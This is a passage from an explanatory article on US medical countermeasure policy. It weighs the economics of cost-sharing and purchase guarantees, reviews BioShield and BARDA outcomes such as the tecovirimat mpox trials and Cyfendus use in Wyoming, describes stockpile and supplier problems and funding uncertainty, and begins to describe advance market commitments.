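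Investors usually want more than that. Suppose they want an average return of $1.50 for every dollar they put in, because they must wait years for a payment that may never come. If the government offers only a guarantee, it must then promise $375 million, and the expected public cost rises to $150 million. If the government also pays half of the development cost, the guarantee falls to $187.5 million and the expected public cost is $125 million. Sharing the cost therefore saves $25 million, as long as the government's cost of capital is lower than the investors'. The case for sharing is stronger still when a firm cannot raise $100 million on any terms, since a guarantee alone would not get the drug made.

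Cost-sharing can also appear to save money because the government is too optimistic. Suppose again that investors only want to break even, but that the company puts its chance of success at 0.2 while the government puts it at 0.4. The company would need a guarantee of $500 million, which the government would expect to cost it $200 million. If the government paid half of the $100 million development cost, the guarantee could fall to $250 million and the government's total expected cost to $150 million. But if the company is right, both schemes cost the government $100 million on average, so cost-sharing saves nothing. HHS officials who gave VaxGen an 80 to 90 percent chance of success would have badly overestimated what they gained by paying its costs.

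The government also has to reduce the guarantee when it starts paying for development. If it covers half the cost and leaves the guarantee at $250 million, a company with only a 0.2 chance of success breaks even, and the guarantee no longer keeps out weak candidates.

Paying in stages limits how much the government loses if a drug fails. If the government splits its $50 million into two equal payments and the drug fails before the second, the government loses $25 million. This works best when the first stage tests whatever is most likely to go wrong. For a vaccine meant to sit in a stockpile for years, an obvious first milestone is proof that it stays potent in storage.

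## What did BioShield and BARDA deliver, and did it work when it was needed?

By July 2024, twenty years after the BioShield Act became law, the US government had used more than $12 billion of BioShield money to support 39 medical countermeasures. That count comes from *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024), by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs both BARDA and the national stockpile. The FDA had approved three of the 39, all treatments for radiation emergencies, before HHS bought them. By 2024 the FDA had approved 22 of the other 36, two more were available under different rules, and six were in late-stage development. ASPR doesn't explain what happened to the remaining six.

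According to an infographic that ASPR published for the anniversary, the government had bought 27 products for national preparedness, and suppliers were storing 12 products on its behalf. The 12 may be among the 27.

Most of this came after BARDA started paying for advanced development. In January 2013, Kadlec counted only eight products bought, under contracts worth $2.7 billion, and the FDA had licensed five of them. The timing fits the case for the 2006 reform, but funding was also higher in the later years, and some candidates had had longer to mature.

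The early contracts turned out better than VaxGen's failure suggests. Of the seven companies that had won BioShield contracts by June 2007, all but VaxGen have products on ASPR's list. Human Genome Sciences' ABthrax, for example, is listed under its generic name, raxibacumab.

Of the 36 products, 22 were approved, a much higher rate than Kadlec's estimate that one candidate in six survives human trials. This is partly because HHS signs BioShield contracts only for products it expects to win approval within ten years, and some were already on sale for other purposes. For example, BioShield bought Neupogen and Neulasta, cancer drugs that restore white blood cells after chemotherapy, for people exposed to radiation. The $12 billion also excludes the early research that the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department paid for.

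### Which threats have a product?

The table shows the BioShield products that ASPR names, with each drug counted once even if it comes in two forms.

| Threat | Products that prevent illness | Products that treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | BioThrax, Cyfendus (vaccines) | Raxibacumab, Anthrasil, Anthim (antitoxins); Nuzyra (antibiotic) |
| Smallpox | Jynneos (vaccine) | TPOXX (tecovirimat), Tembexa (brincidofovir) |
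| Botulinum toxin | None | HBAT (antitoxin) |
| Ebola, Zaire species | Ervebo (vaccine) | Inmazeb, Ebanga (antibodies) |
| Ebola, other species | None | None |
| Marburg virus | None | None |
| Plague, tularemia, glanders, melioidosis, typhus | None | None |
| Nerve agents | None | Seizalam (stops seizures) |
| Opioids used as weapons | None | Opvee |
| Radiation | Thyroshield | Ca-DTPA, Zn-DTPA, Nplate, Neupogen, Leukine, Neulasta |
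| Burns, including those from a nuclear blast | None | Nexobrid, Recell, StrataGraft, Silverlon, donated skin |

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) lists ten biological agents that the Department of Homeland Security has found to be material threats. BioShield has products for four of them, and the Ebola products work only against the Zaire species. Twelve of the 27 products in the budget's table treat radiation injuries or burns, partly because BARDA looks for drugs and dressings that hospitals also use every day.

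Doctors can sometimes treat a disease even where the table has a blank. Ordinary antibiotics work against plague and the four other bacterial diseases in its row, unless an attacker uses a resistant strain. Marburg has no such fallback. When Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak in November 2025, it asked the United States for up to 5,000 doses of an experimental vaccine and 25 courses of an experimental antibody treatment. BARDA had paid for the advanced development of both. The health secretary approved 2,500 doses and all 25 courses, and the first of them arrived within about two weeks. A trial began on December 8 and vaccinated 527 people, but no new cases appeared, so the trial could not show whether the vaccine worked. The outbreak killed nine of the 14 people with confirmed infections.

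BARDA's push funding had at least produced something to send. But under ASPR's July 2026 plan, BARDA would start developing countermeasures for Bundibugyo virus, another species of Ebola, after an outbreak had already begun.

### Why BARDA reports a larger number

ASPR also credits BARDA's investments with 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances as of March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. The 110 include BioShield products and many that BioShield never bought.

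BioShield can fund only countermeasures against material threats. BARDA's development budget also pays for work on drug-resistant infections and on tools that might help against many diseases, and BARDA has separate money for pandemic influenza. The first BARDA-supported product to win approval, in 2007, was Sanofi Pasteur's influenza vaccine. By the end of 2023, BARDA-supported products had 38 cleared uses for diagnostics and devices, 23 approved uses for treatments and 23 for vaccines, according to *BARDA Products Achieve 85th FDA Market Authorization*. Nearly half of these were for tests or devices, and a drug with two approved uses can apparently count twice.

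The portfolio of products still in development is even larger. GHTC (2026), a coalition that lobbies for global health research, credits BARDA with advancing at least 93 products against drug-resistant infections and 127 against COVID-19. BARDA began funding antibiotics after concluding in 2010 that private research on them had collapsed and that no candidate was advanced enough for BioShield. Three of the resulting drugs have won approval.

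BioShield's budget is similar in size to BARDA's development budget. *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), from the industry group Alliance for Biosecurity, puts BARDA's 2025 development budget at $1.015 billion and BioShield's at $825 million. The stockpile received another $980 million.

### Approval without patients

Smallpox virus survives only in two laboratories, so nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients. Since 2002 the FDA has accepted animal evidence of effectiveness for such products, including anthrax drugs, under a regulation called the Animal Rule. It sets four conditions:

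1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one animal species, or in a single species that predicts the human response well enough.
3. The animal studies measure a benefit that people would want, usually survival.
4. Researchers know enough about how the product behaves in animals and in people to choose an effective human dose.

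The company must still test safety in human volunteers, and must study the product in patients if an attack or outbreak makes that possible.

The FDA approved tecovirimat, the smallpox drug sold as TPOXX, by this route in 2018. The evidence included four studies of lethal infections in monkeys and safety data from 359 healthy adults, according to *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research.

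Testing the drug on those 359 people could reveal common side effects but not rare ones. A side effect that strikes one person in a thousand has a 70 percent chance of not appearing in a group that size. The animal studies are limited in a different way, because researchers choose how soon after infection to treat each monkey, whereas patients see a doctor after they feel ill, sometimes many days later. An Animal Rule approval is therefore good evidence that a drug can work in a living body, but much weaker evidence of how many patients it would save in an emergency.

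### The mpox outbreak

In 2022, mpox, a disease caused by a close relative of the smallpox virus, spread around the world. The outbreak let doctors try smallpox countermeasures on sick people.

The vaccine worked well in people without HIV. *Evaluating the advancements and efficacies in pharmacological Mpox treatments* cites a study from Charité, a Berlin hospital, which found that people without HIV who received one dose of Imvanex, the European brand of Jynneos, were 84 percent less likely to catch mpox than comparable unvaccinated people. A single dose did not protect people with HIV well enough, a serious gap because many of those at highest risk had HIV.

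The supply of Jynneos is harder to assess. ASPR's anniversary article says the vaccine helped to curb the mpox outbreak, but it doesn't give the number of usable doses on hand when the outbreak began. BARDA now plans to buy a freeze-dried version that keeps better, partly to replace the doses used against mpox. In 2025 the United States donated nearly 240,000 doses to six African countries, according to ASPR (2025).

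Early results for tecovirimat also looked good, but they couldn't show whether the drug worked. *Clinical Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients With Mpox Who Received Tecovirimat* reports that, in a New York City health system, 81 of the 85 patients who finished treatment and came back for a check-up had recovered completely. The study had no untreated group for comparison, and most people recover from mpox without any drug.

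Two large trials tested tecovirimat in people with mpox. In one, PALM007, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases randomly assigned 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to tecovirimat or a placebo. The patients had clade I mpox, the more dangerous of the two main branches of the virus, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Tecovirimat did not heal skin lesions faster than the placebo or reduce deaths.

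STOMP, a trial sponsored by the National Institutes of Health, made a similar comparison in several countries for clade II, the branch of the virus behind the 2022 outbreak. Most participants had healthy immune systems. An interim analysis found no difference in healing time or pain, and the trial ended early. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two more placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit. In all four trials, the drug was about as safe as the placebo, whereas earlier safety testing had included only healthy adults.

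ASPR's 2024 article, published before the results of these trials, lists "two smallpox antivirals used to curb the mpox outbreak" among BioShield's successes. Doctors did use one of them, tecovirimat, but the trials give no reason to think it curbed the outbreak. The other, brincidofovir, may be no better against mpox. *Tecovirimat is active against various MPXV strains* (Higashi-Kuwata, Kato and colleagues) found that, in laboratory tests, tecovirimat acted against several strains of the mpox virus but brincidofovir had no detectable specific effect.

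### Could tecovirimat still work against smallpox?

Tecovirimat could still work, mainly because the patients in the trials started treatment late. Most STOMP participants took their first dose more than five days after falling ill, according to *Mpox 2022 to 2025 Update*, while the monkeys in the studies that supported the drug's approval got it early.

In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of treatment timing. They infected 32 monkeys with mpox and divided them into four groups of eight. Three groups received tecovirimat for 14 days, starting on day 2, 5 or 9 after infection, and the fourth received nothing.

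| Treatment began | Stage of illness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Before symptoms | Only 2 of 8 animals developed lesions that progressed |
| Day 5 | First symptoms | Far fewer lesions than in untreated animals |
| Day 9 | Peak of illness | No clear difference from untreated animals |
| Never | | 2 of 8 animals became so ill that researchers put them down |

In the monkey study, lesions took about as long to heal in every group, even when early treatment with tecovirimat had prevented most of them. Healing time was the main measure in PALM007 and STOMP, so those trials might have missed a real benefit. But SIGA Technologies, which makes tecovirimat, paid for the monkey study and helped design and analyze it, and the staff who counted the lesions knew which animals had received the drug.

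Weaker evidence comes from patients. *Association of Tecovirimat Therapy With Mpox Symptom Improvement*, a study from the Seattle area, found that severely ill people who started the drug early began to improve after a median of 8 days, compared with 15 days for those who never took it. Those who started late did no better than untreated patients. The study did not assign treatment at random, so the patients who started early may have differed in other ways. Early treatment also did not clearly shorten the whole illness.

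Smallpox is also much deadlier than mpox, and the FDA approved tecovirimat because it kept infected animals alive. PALM007 found no effect on deaths, but a trial of 597 patients may be too small to detect one when most people survive the disease.

Still, the trials should lower expectations for tecovirimat. The first victims of a smallpox attack would probably not see a doctor until they had a rash, and few doctors would suspect smallpox. If the drug works only in the first days of an infection, it could do little for these patients. It might do much more for their relatives and nurses, if health officials could find them and deliver the drug within a few days. The value of the stockpile would then depend heavily on testing and delivery, which a contract to buy capsules does not cover.

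### Thirteen people in Wyoming

Emergent developed Cyfendus, the newer anthrax vaccine, under the name NuThrax. Its 2023 approval was based partly on safety and immune response in human volunteers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2023). The vaccine raised antibodies to levels that had protected animals.

In August 2024, anthrax broke out among cattle in Wyoming, and the stockpile sent Cyfendus for people who had handled the carcasses. *Cyfendus for Postexposure Prophylaxis after Inhalation Anthrax Exposures in Wyoming* (Tillman, Waranius and colleagues, NEJM Evidence, 2026) describes what happened to 13 people, most of them exposed while cutting open dead animals. Ten might have inhaled anthrax, the most dangerous form of exposure.

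All ten took antibiotics for 60 days, and one of the three people with only skin exposure took a shorter course. Six of the ten also received Cyfendus and reported only mild side effects, such as a sore arm. Nobody developed anthrax.

That is weak evidence that the vaccine worked, because the four people who declined it also stayed healthy. The antibiotics may have protected everyone, or perhaps nobody had inhaled enough spores to fall ill. Every test for the bacterium or its toxin came back negative.

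Two of the four people who refused the vaccine were under 18, and nobody has studied it in that age group. Some people saw no point in it once they learned they would have to finish the antibiotics anyway. People who complete the older BioThrax series can stop taking antibiotics, but researchers don't yet know whether that is safe with Cyfendus. HHS got the vaccine it had wanted, one that worked in fewer doses, but the length of the antibiotic course mattered more to a rancher deciding whether to accept an injection.

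Better evidence may take a long time. Emergent has registered a study of about 250 people who receive Cyfendus after a real exposure, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Clinical Benefit and Safety Following CYFENDUS Administration for Post-Exposure Prophylaxis*. Syfrah, another trial registry site, lists the study's start date as November 2035.

BioShield products have also helped in other small emergencies. Doctors have given the botulism antitoxin to people with naturally occurring cases. In 2024 the stockpile sent an anthrax antibody to a patient in Louisiana who had caught a rare form of the disease linked to welding. The patient did well, but had also received antibiotics. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, the United States supplied diagnostic tests and doses of Inmazeb. The outbreak still killed 45 of the 64 people with confirmed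 or probable infections. Nobody can tell from those totals how many lives Inmazeb saved without knowing who received it and when.

### What is an unused stockpile worth?

Most of what BioShield bought has never been tested by the attack it was meant for. A stockpile can be worth buying even if it is never used, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down. But an insurance policy states what it will pay, whereas nobody knows how much harm a stockpile would prevent.

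A rough calculation shows how much BioShield's value depends on the share of damage the stockpile would prevent. BioShield's $12 billion over twenty years comes to $600 million a year. Kadlec quotes a White House strategy that put the possible economic cost of a single large biological attack at more than $1 trillion. If the stockpile prevented a tenth of that damage, it would save $100 billion, and BioShield would break even if the chance of such an attack were 0.6 percent a year, or about one attack in 167 years. If the stockpile prevented only a hundredth, the chance would have to be 6 percent a year, or about one attack in 17 years.

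The full cost of BARDA's development budget, BioShield and the stockpile was higher, at $2.82 billion in 2025. At that annual cost, a stockpile that prevented a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion attack would break even if such an attack happened about once every 35 years. The $2.82 billion overstates the cost of preparing for attacks, since much of it goes to natural diseases and to supplies for other emergencies. But $1 trillion is closer to a worst case than to an average, and an attacker might choose an agent that nothing in the stockpile can treat or prevent.

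People pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average, because a fire could ruin them. A government can reasonably do the same to prepare for an attack that might kill hundreds of thousands of people.

Nobody has good estimates of the chance of an attack, but trials and outbreaks can improve estimates of how much harm a product would prevent. The tecovirimat trials did this, though the results were disappointing. A countermeasure can also be useful without an attack. HHS bought Jynneos for smallpox, but its clearest benefit so far has been against mpox.

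The purchase commitment can't be credited with all of these products, because some would have existed anyway. BioThrax and the cancer drugs were already on the market, and BioShield paid for doses and in some cases for evidence that they worked against a new threat. Smallpox antivirals and anthrax antitoxins had almost no other buyers, so the government's promise probably deserves much more of the credit for those products.

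A stockpile might also discourage attacks. Kadlec points out that investigators struggled to trace the 2001 anthrax letters, and this difficulty makes threats of punishment less effective as a deterrent. A vaccine that limits the damage could deter attackers even if no one can identify them. But an attacker could switch to another agent. Al Qaeda, which built a laboratory for anthrax in Afghanistan, was also interested in plague and tularemia, and BioShield has bought nothing specifically for either. Biological attacks on Americans were rare before the stockpile existed, so their rarity since then is weak evidence that it deters anyone.

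## What happens to a market with one buyer who can change its mind?

Vaccines expire, so a government that wants to keep a stockpile full has to keep buying after it has bought what it first promised to buy. Suppliers come to depend on these repeat orders, and so does the government, which may have no one else to buy from.

### What does it cost to keep a stockpile full?

In October 2007, GAO reported that anthrax vaccine worth more than $12 million had expired in the US stockpile. HHS had acquired about 10 million doses of BioThrax by 2006 and had just bought 10 million more. GAO warned that the stockpile could lose more than $100 million worth of vaccine a year starting in 2008.

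A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The first 10 million doses cost $242.7 million, or about $24 each. If a dose keeps for four years, a stockpile of 20 million needs 5 million new doses a year, which cost about $120 million. Over twenty years the government would buy the whole stockpile five times, for $2.4 billion.

GAO thought the government could avoid much of this waste. The armed forces were the only other large user of BioThrax, and they vaccinated troops continually. If HHS and the military shared one inventory and used the oldest doses first, troops would receive vaccine that would otherwise expire. HHS officials worried about moving money between departments, though military officials said money was not the problem. The departments also relied on different laws to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, but GAO did not consider this insurmountable. Meanwhile, HHS planned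 to keep three expired lots for use in an emergency, which FDA rules prohibited.

Few civilians need an anthrax vaccine, so without the military there was no everyday demand to use up old doses. This is a practical argument for BARDA's preference for burn dressings and cancer drugs that hospitals already use.

ASPR is still making repeat purchases. In May 2026 it added about $64.5 million to a ten-year contract for botulism antitoxin, according to the antitoxin's maker, Emergent BioSolutions (2026). A month later ASPR added $52.7 million to a ten-year contract for ACAM2000, the standard smallpox vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions (2026) says that the order includes replacement lots of diluent, the liquid that staff mix with the vaccine before giving it.

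Project BioShield usually pays for the first purchase of a new product, and the national stockpile's budget later pays to replace it. Each BioShield success therefore adds to the stockpile's future costs. ASPR's *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget* forecast that ten products would move to the stockpile's budget by fiscal 2026. The consultancy Everglade, in *ASPR's PHEMCE Multiyear Budget (MYB) for FY 2025-2029*, reports that two have moved, though the two counts may not cover the same products. Everglade finds that if funding stays at its 2026 level, the stockpile will be more than $4 billion short of what it needs to take on new products and replace old ones through 2029.

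### One buyer and one main supplier

Emergent, the maker of BioThrax, bought other companies' countermeasures. After buying VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, it acquired Cangene and its antitoxins in 2014. In 2017 it bought ACAM2000 from Sanofi and ABthrax, originally Human Genome Sciences' drug, from GlaxoSmithKline. It then owned products from three of the six other companies that had won BioShield contracts by June 2007. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline were large drug companies of the kind BioShield was meant to attract.

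The New York Times reported in March 2021 that, for most of the 2010s, the government spent nearly half of the stockpile's roughly $500 million annual budget on Emergent's anthrax vaccines. It also found that Emergent had spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying since 2010, about as much as AstraZeneca, a far larger company. Emergent responded that it had invested in protecting the public when almost no one else would.

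That answer is partly convincing, since large companies had stayed away from BioShield and somebody had to run the factories. But a government with only one supplier faces the hold-up problem in reverse, because the supplier can ask for more money and refusing to pay might leave the country without a vaccine. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that HHS had agreed to pay more than twice the previous price per dose for ACAM2000. The price alone doesn't prove that Emergent exploited its position, because a small order has to cover the same fixed costs as a large one.

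Emergent was also vulnerable, as its lobbying against VaxGen's contract showed. A company in this position has good reason to spend money influencing the buyer, and may get a better return from that than from improving its product.

In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS gave Emergent a contract worth $628 million, mostly to reserve capacity at a plant in Baltimore. In early 2021 Emergent contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was making in the same building. HHS and Emergent ended the contract that November.

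Two House committees reported in May 2022 that quality failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, and that officials had known of serious problems at the plant when they awarded the contract. The committees also accused Emergent of hiding evidence from FDA inspectors, for example by removing tags that marked suspect batches. Emergent replied that it had been open with the FDA, Congress and its partners about the state of the plant. HHS had reserved a factory without making sure it could produce usable vaccine, and a reservation fee gives the owner little reason to check this before an emergency.

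### An approved antibiotic with few customers

A company can go bankrupt even after its drug is approved when the government pays for development but not for the finished product. BARDA gave Achaogen, a small California company, contracts worth up to about $124 million to develop plazomicin, an antibiotic for resistant infections. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018. Achaogen sold less than $1 million worth of it that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

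Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for patients older drugs can't help, because heavy use makes bacteria more likely to become resistant. This is sensible, but it reduces what the company earns from the drug. Patients also take antibiotics for only days or weeks, while people with chronic diseases may take a drug for years.

The lack of a buyer wasn't Achaogen's only problem. The FDA approved plazomicin for complicated urinary tract infections but turned it down for bloodstream infections, where doctors had fewer alternatives and the company might have charged more. Still, BARDA had judged the drug worth developing, and the drug had passed the FDA's review for its main use. If a company can do that and go bankrupt within a year, other firms will hesitate to accept even generous development money. (The Indian drugmaker Cipla bought plazomicin in the bankruptcy, so the drug itself survived.)

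The United Kingdom tried a different arrangement in 2022, when the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed annual fee for access to each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much its doctors used them. The fee was up to £10 million per drug, under contracts that could last ten years. Under this kind of subscription, the company has no reason to push sales, and doctors can hold the drug back without ruining its maker. But one country's subscription is too small to support an antibiotic, so companies need several health systems to pay similar fees.

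One of the two antibiotics was cefiderocol, made by the Japanese company Shionogi. CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* reports that the US government placed its own order in August 2026, buying $36.9 million worth through Project BioShield. The contract, signed in April, could be worth up to $482 million. It also covers plans for a US manufacturing site, wider use in children with pneumonia, and studies of whether the drug works against plague and melioidosis, two diseases for which BioShield had no specific product in 2024.

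| | English subscription | BioShield contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the government pays for | Access to the drug | Delivered stock and development work |
| Does income depend on how many patients use it? | No | Not for the stockpile orders |
| Largest possible value | £100 million over ten years | $482 million |
| What the government can still decide | Whether to extend the contract | Whether to place each further order |

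Both arrangements give Shionogi income that doesn't depend on how many patients need the drug. But a drug that treats only ordinary resistant infections would not qualify for BioShield, which buys only countermeasures against material threats. Plazomicin might have qualified, because BARDA had supported it partly as a treatment for plague and tularemia, but ASPR does not list it among BioShield products. In December 2019, eight months after Achaogen's bankruptcy, BARDA awarded a BioShield contract worth up to $285 million for Nuzyra, an antibiotic it wanted for anthrax.

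The $482 million is a ceiling, so an investor can't treat all of it as guaranteed income. Contracts like this one contain options, which let the government buy more later on agreed terms but don't oblige it to. The supplier has to be ready to deliver while the government waits to see what it needs and can afford.

### From ten years of money to one

BioShield's original fund provided ten years of funding in advance. When it ran out in 2013, Congress authorized $2.8 billion for the next five years. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress now appropriated the money one year at a time. It provided $255 million for each of 2014 and 2015 and a total of about $2.24 billion over the five years, a fifth less than it had authorized.

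Congress authorized another $7.1 billion in 2019, this time for ten years, but still appropriated the money one year at a time. A company deciding in 2019 whether to start an eight-year project could see that Congress intended to keep funding BioShield but had provided only the first year's money.

In practice, the amounts have been fairly steady. BioShield received $820 million in 2023 (Alliance for Biosecurity, 2024) and $850 million in 2026 (ASPR, 2026). The 2026 amount is more than three times the 2014 figure. But the money often arrives late. The president signed the 2026 health appropriations on February 3, four months into the fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*).

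The law that created BARDA has also partly lapsed. Congress renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023 or earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) explains that most of these provisions authorized appropriations, and that Congress kept funding several of the programs anyway. Congress extended seven other provisions until the end of 2024. In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wrote that Congress had extended the basic authorities but still needed to update the Act comprehensively.

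Committees in both chambers approved competing renewal bills in July 2023. According to Citeline's *US FDA Gets Wanted Pathogen Program, Manufacturers Get Longer BARDA Contracts*, manufacturers stood to gain longer BARDA contracts. A Senate committee's summary, *PAHPARA Section by Section*, describes a bill that would have extended BioShield through 2033. One dispute was whether the law should also cover ordinary drug shortages. The Senate bill did so at length, while the House majority thought most of that subject belonged elsewhere.

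The lapse did not shut BARDA down or stop BioShield's purchases, so its direct effect on suppliers is easy to exaggerate, but it did delay changes that suppliers wanted. ASTHO's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, told a 2026 meeting that the failure to renew the law creates uncertainty.

### The cancelled mRNA vaccines

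The government has also cancelled contracts for reasons that had little to do with the supplier's performance. In July 2024 BARDA awarded Moderna $176 million to develop a pandemic influenza vaccine, as Scrip's *Amid Growing Pandemic Fears, Moderna Gets BARDA Funding For Flu Program* reported. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. In January 2025 HHS added about $590 million for late-stage trials and gained the right to buy doses.

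HHS cancelled the larger award in May 2025, four months after a new administration took office. A spokesman said that mRNA technology remained under-tested and that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justified. On the same day, Moderna announced that the vaccine had produced a strong antibody response in an early trial of about 300 healthy adults. Such a result would normally take a vaccine into larger trials, though it does not prove that the vaccine prevents influenza.

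In August 2025 HHS announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines failed to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that HHS would fund safer, broader vaccines that kept working as viruses mutated.

Critics answered that this was the wrong test. COVID-19 vaccines often failed to prevent mild infections but greatly reduced severe illness and death, and manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus faster than most other kinds. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, said he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in his 50 years in the field. The critics have the stronger scientific argument, because a pandemic vaccine is valuable mainly for keeping people alive, and it has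 to arrive early to do that.

These awards mostly paid for development, and HHS had not promised to buy a finished vaccine. Push funding is supposed to stop when a project looks unpromising. But in 2025 HHS ended support for a whole technology at once, so no company could have saved its project by meeting its next milestone. HHS did let a few late-stage contracts finish, to preserve what taxpayers had already invested.

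A signed purchase contract is safer, but standard federal terms still let the government end it for its own convenience. The government must then pay for the work already done, but not for the profit the supplier expected to earn on the rest, which is most of the value of a purchase commitment.

### Where BARDA stood in late 2026

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut BARDA's development money by 38 percent and BioShield's funding by 15 percent, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. The House bill would raise both slightly, according to the text Fleetwood quotes in *Congress Wants $3.3 Billion for Future Influenza Pandemic, Vaccines, Other Medical Countermeasures*, published in a newsletter hostile to the spending. The Alliance for Biosecurity, whose members sell countermeasures to the government, wants much more funding.

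| | BARDA development | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | $1,050 million | $850 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $654 million | $725 million |
| House bill for 2027 | $1,060 million | $880 million |
| Industry request for 2027 | $1,400 million | $1,000 million |

The government's own health agencies put the need far higher than any of these. In July 2026 they estimated that BARDA should receive $33.2 billion over the next three fiscal years, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. Suppliers can't rely much on that estimate, because it is about six times what Congress has been providing and, as ASPR notes, it describes need and does not replace the president's request.

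KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own health funding bill on November 16. That month, Congress had not yet agreed even on overall spending totals for the fiscal year that began on October 1, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

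On November 24, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another bill to renew the preparedness law. Trahan's office said in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) that the 2023 lapse had created uncertainty for private partners and countermeasure supply chains. The 2023 bills advanced beyond introduction but did not become law.

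Suppliers may also have to deal with a different part of the government. Under a September 2026 agreement, the National Institutes of Health can transfer money to the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, which will award contracts for the advanced development of countermeasures. The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* covers pandemic influenza and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, so the work overlaps with BARDA's. A second office could give companies another chance at funding, but either side can end the agreement with 180 days' notice, far less time than it takes to develop a drug.

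### How much doubt can a promise survive?

The invented drug from the first section, which costs $100 million to develop, can show how much doubt a company will tolerate. The government's $300 million guarantee is worth $120 million to the company on average. If the government breaks its promise, possible emergency sales are still worth $24 million. Let h be the probability that the government keeps its promise. The company's expected income, in millions of dollars, is

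120h + 24(1 − h)

This reaches $100 million when h is 76/96, or about 0.79. Below that, the company does not start.

| Chance that the government pays | Expected income | Does the company invest? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $120 million | Yes |
| 90 percent | $110.4 million | Yes |
| 80 percent | $100.8 million | Just |
| 70 percent | $91.2 million | No |
| 50 percent | $72 million | No |

(In the first section, a one-in-five chance of default was enough to stop the company, because that calculation left out emergency sales.)

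Those emergency sales may be worth less than $24 million, because a government that has already broken one promise might bargain hard when the virus arrives. If it pushed the company's margin down from $600 million to $200 million, they would be worth only $8 million, and h would have to be at least 0.82.

Because the promise has to last for years, a 79 percent chance that it survives requires a low risk of cancellation each year. Suppose development takes eight years and the government could cancel in any of them. For the promise to have a 79 percent chance of surviving all eight, its chance of surviving each year must be 97 percent. If the yearly chance is 95 percent, the chance of surviving all eight drops to 66 percent, expected income falls to about $88 million, and the company does not invest. In reality, the risk varies from year to year and is probably highest after an election.

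The government can offer more money to make up for the doubt. A company that trusted it completely would accept a guarantee of $250 million, but one that saw a 5 percent risk of cancellation each year would need about $346 million. If the government then kept its promise, it would pay $138 million on average instead of $100 million because the company had doubted it.

Paying earlier also helps. If the government covered half of the development cost and left the guarantee at $300 million, the company would risk only $50 million and would invest even if it thought the promise had just a 27 percent chance of being kept. Moderna's experience shows that the government can cancel development money too, but a company keeps what it has already received. A guarantee that high would also attract weak candidates, however. Handing the full sum to an independent trustee at the start would avoid that problem,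 and the company would no longer depend on eight separate budgets.

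## How does an advance market commitment work, and did the first one succeed?

An advance market commitment is open to any supplier whose product meets its specification, whereas BioShield's contracts go to named suppliers. The economist Michael Kremer developed the ideas behind it in two papers in 2000, and he and Rachel Glennerster proposed the mechanism in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. They wanted vaccines for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Companies had little reason to try to develop these vaccines because of those countries' poverty and the hold-up problem.

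A working group at the Center for Global Development turned the idea into a practical proposal in 2005, according to Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*. It suggested trying the method both on vaccines that were years away and on vaccines close to market. (All three economists helped to design the first commitment, so they know it well but are not neutral.)

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine that was close to market. The vaccine protects against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, mostly through pneumonia. The governments promised $1.45 billion and the foundation $50 million, CGD notes. The program opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's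 agency, bought the vaccine.

### The parts of the commitment

| Part | How the pneumococcal commitment handled it |
|---|---|
| Specification | A published profile set the minimum technical standards for a vaccine |
| Independent judge | A separate committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile |
| Supply obligation | Each supplier pledged a number of doses a year for up to ten years |
| Subsidy | The fund added $3.50 to the price of each dose until the supplier's share ran out |
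| Tail price | The supplier could charge at most $3.50 a dose, with or without the subsidy |
| Demand | 73 poor countries could order the vaccine, paying about 20 cents a dose themselves |

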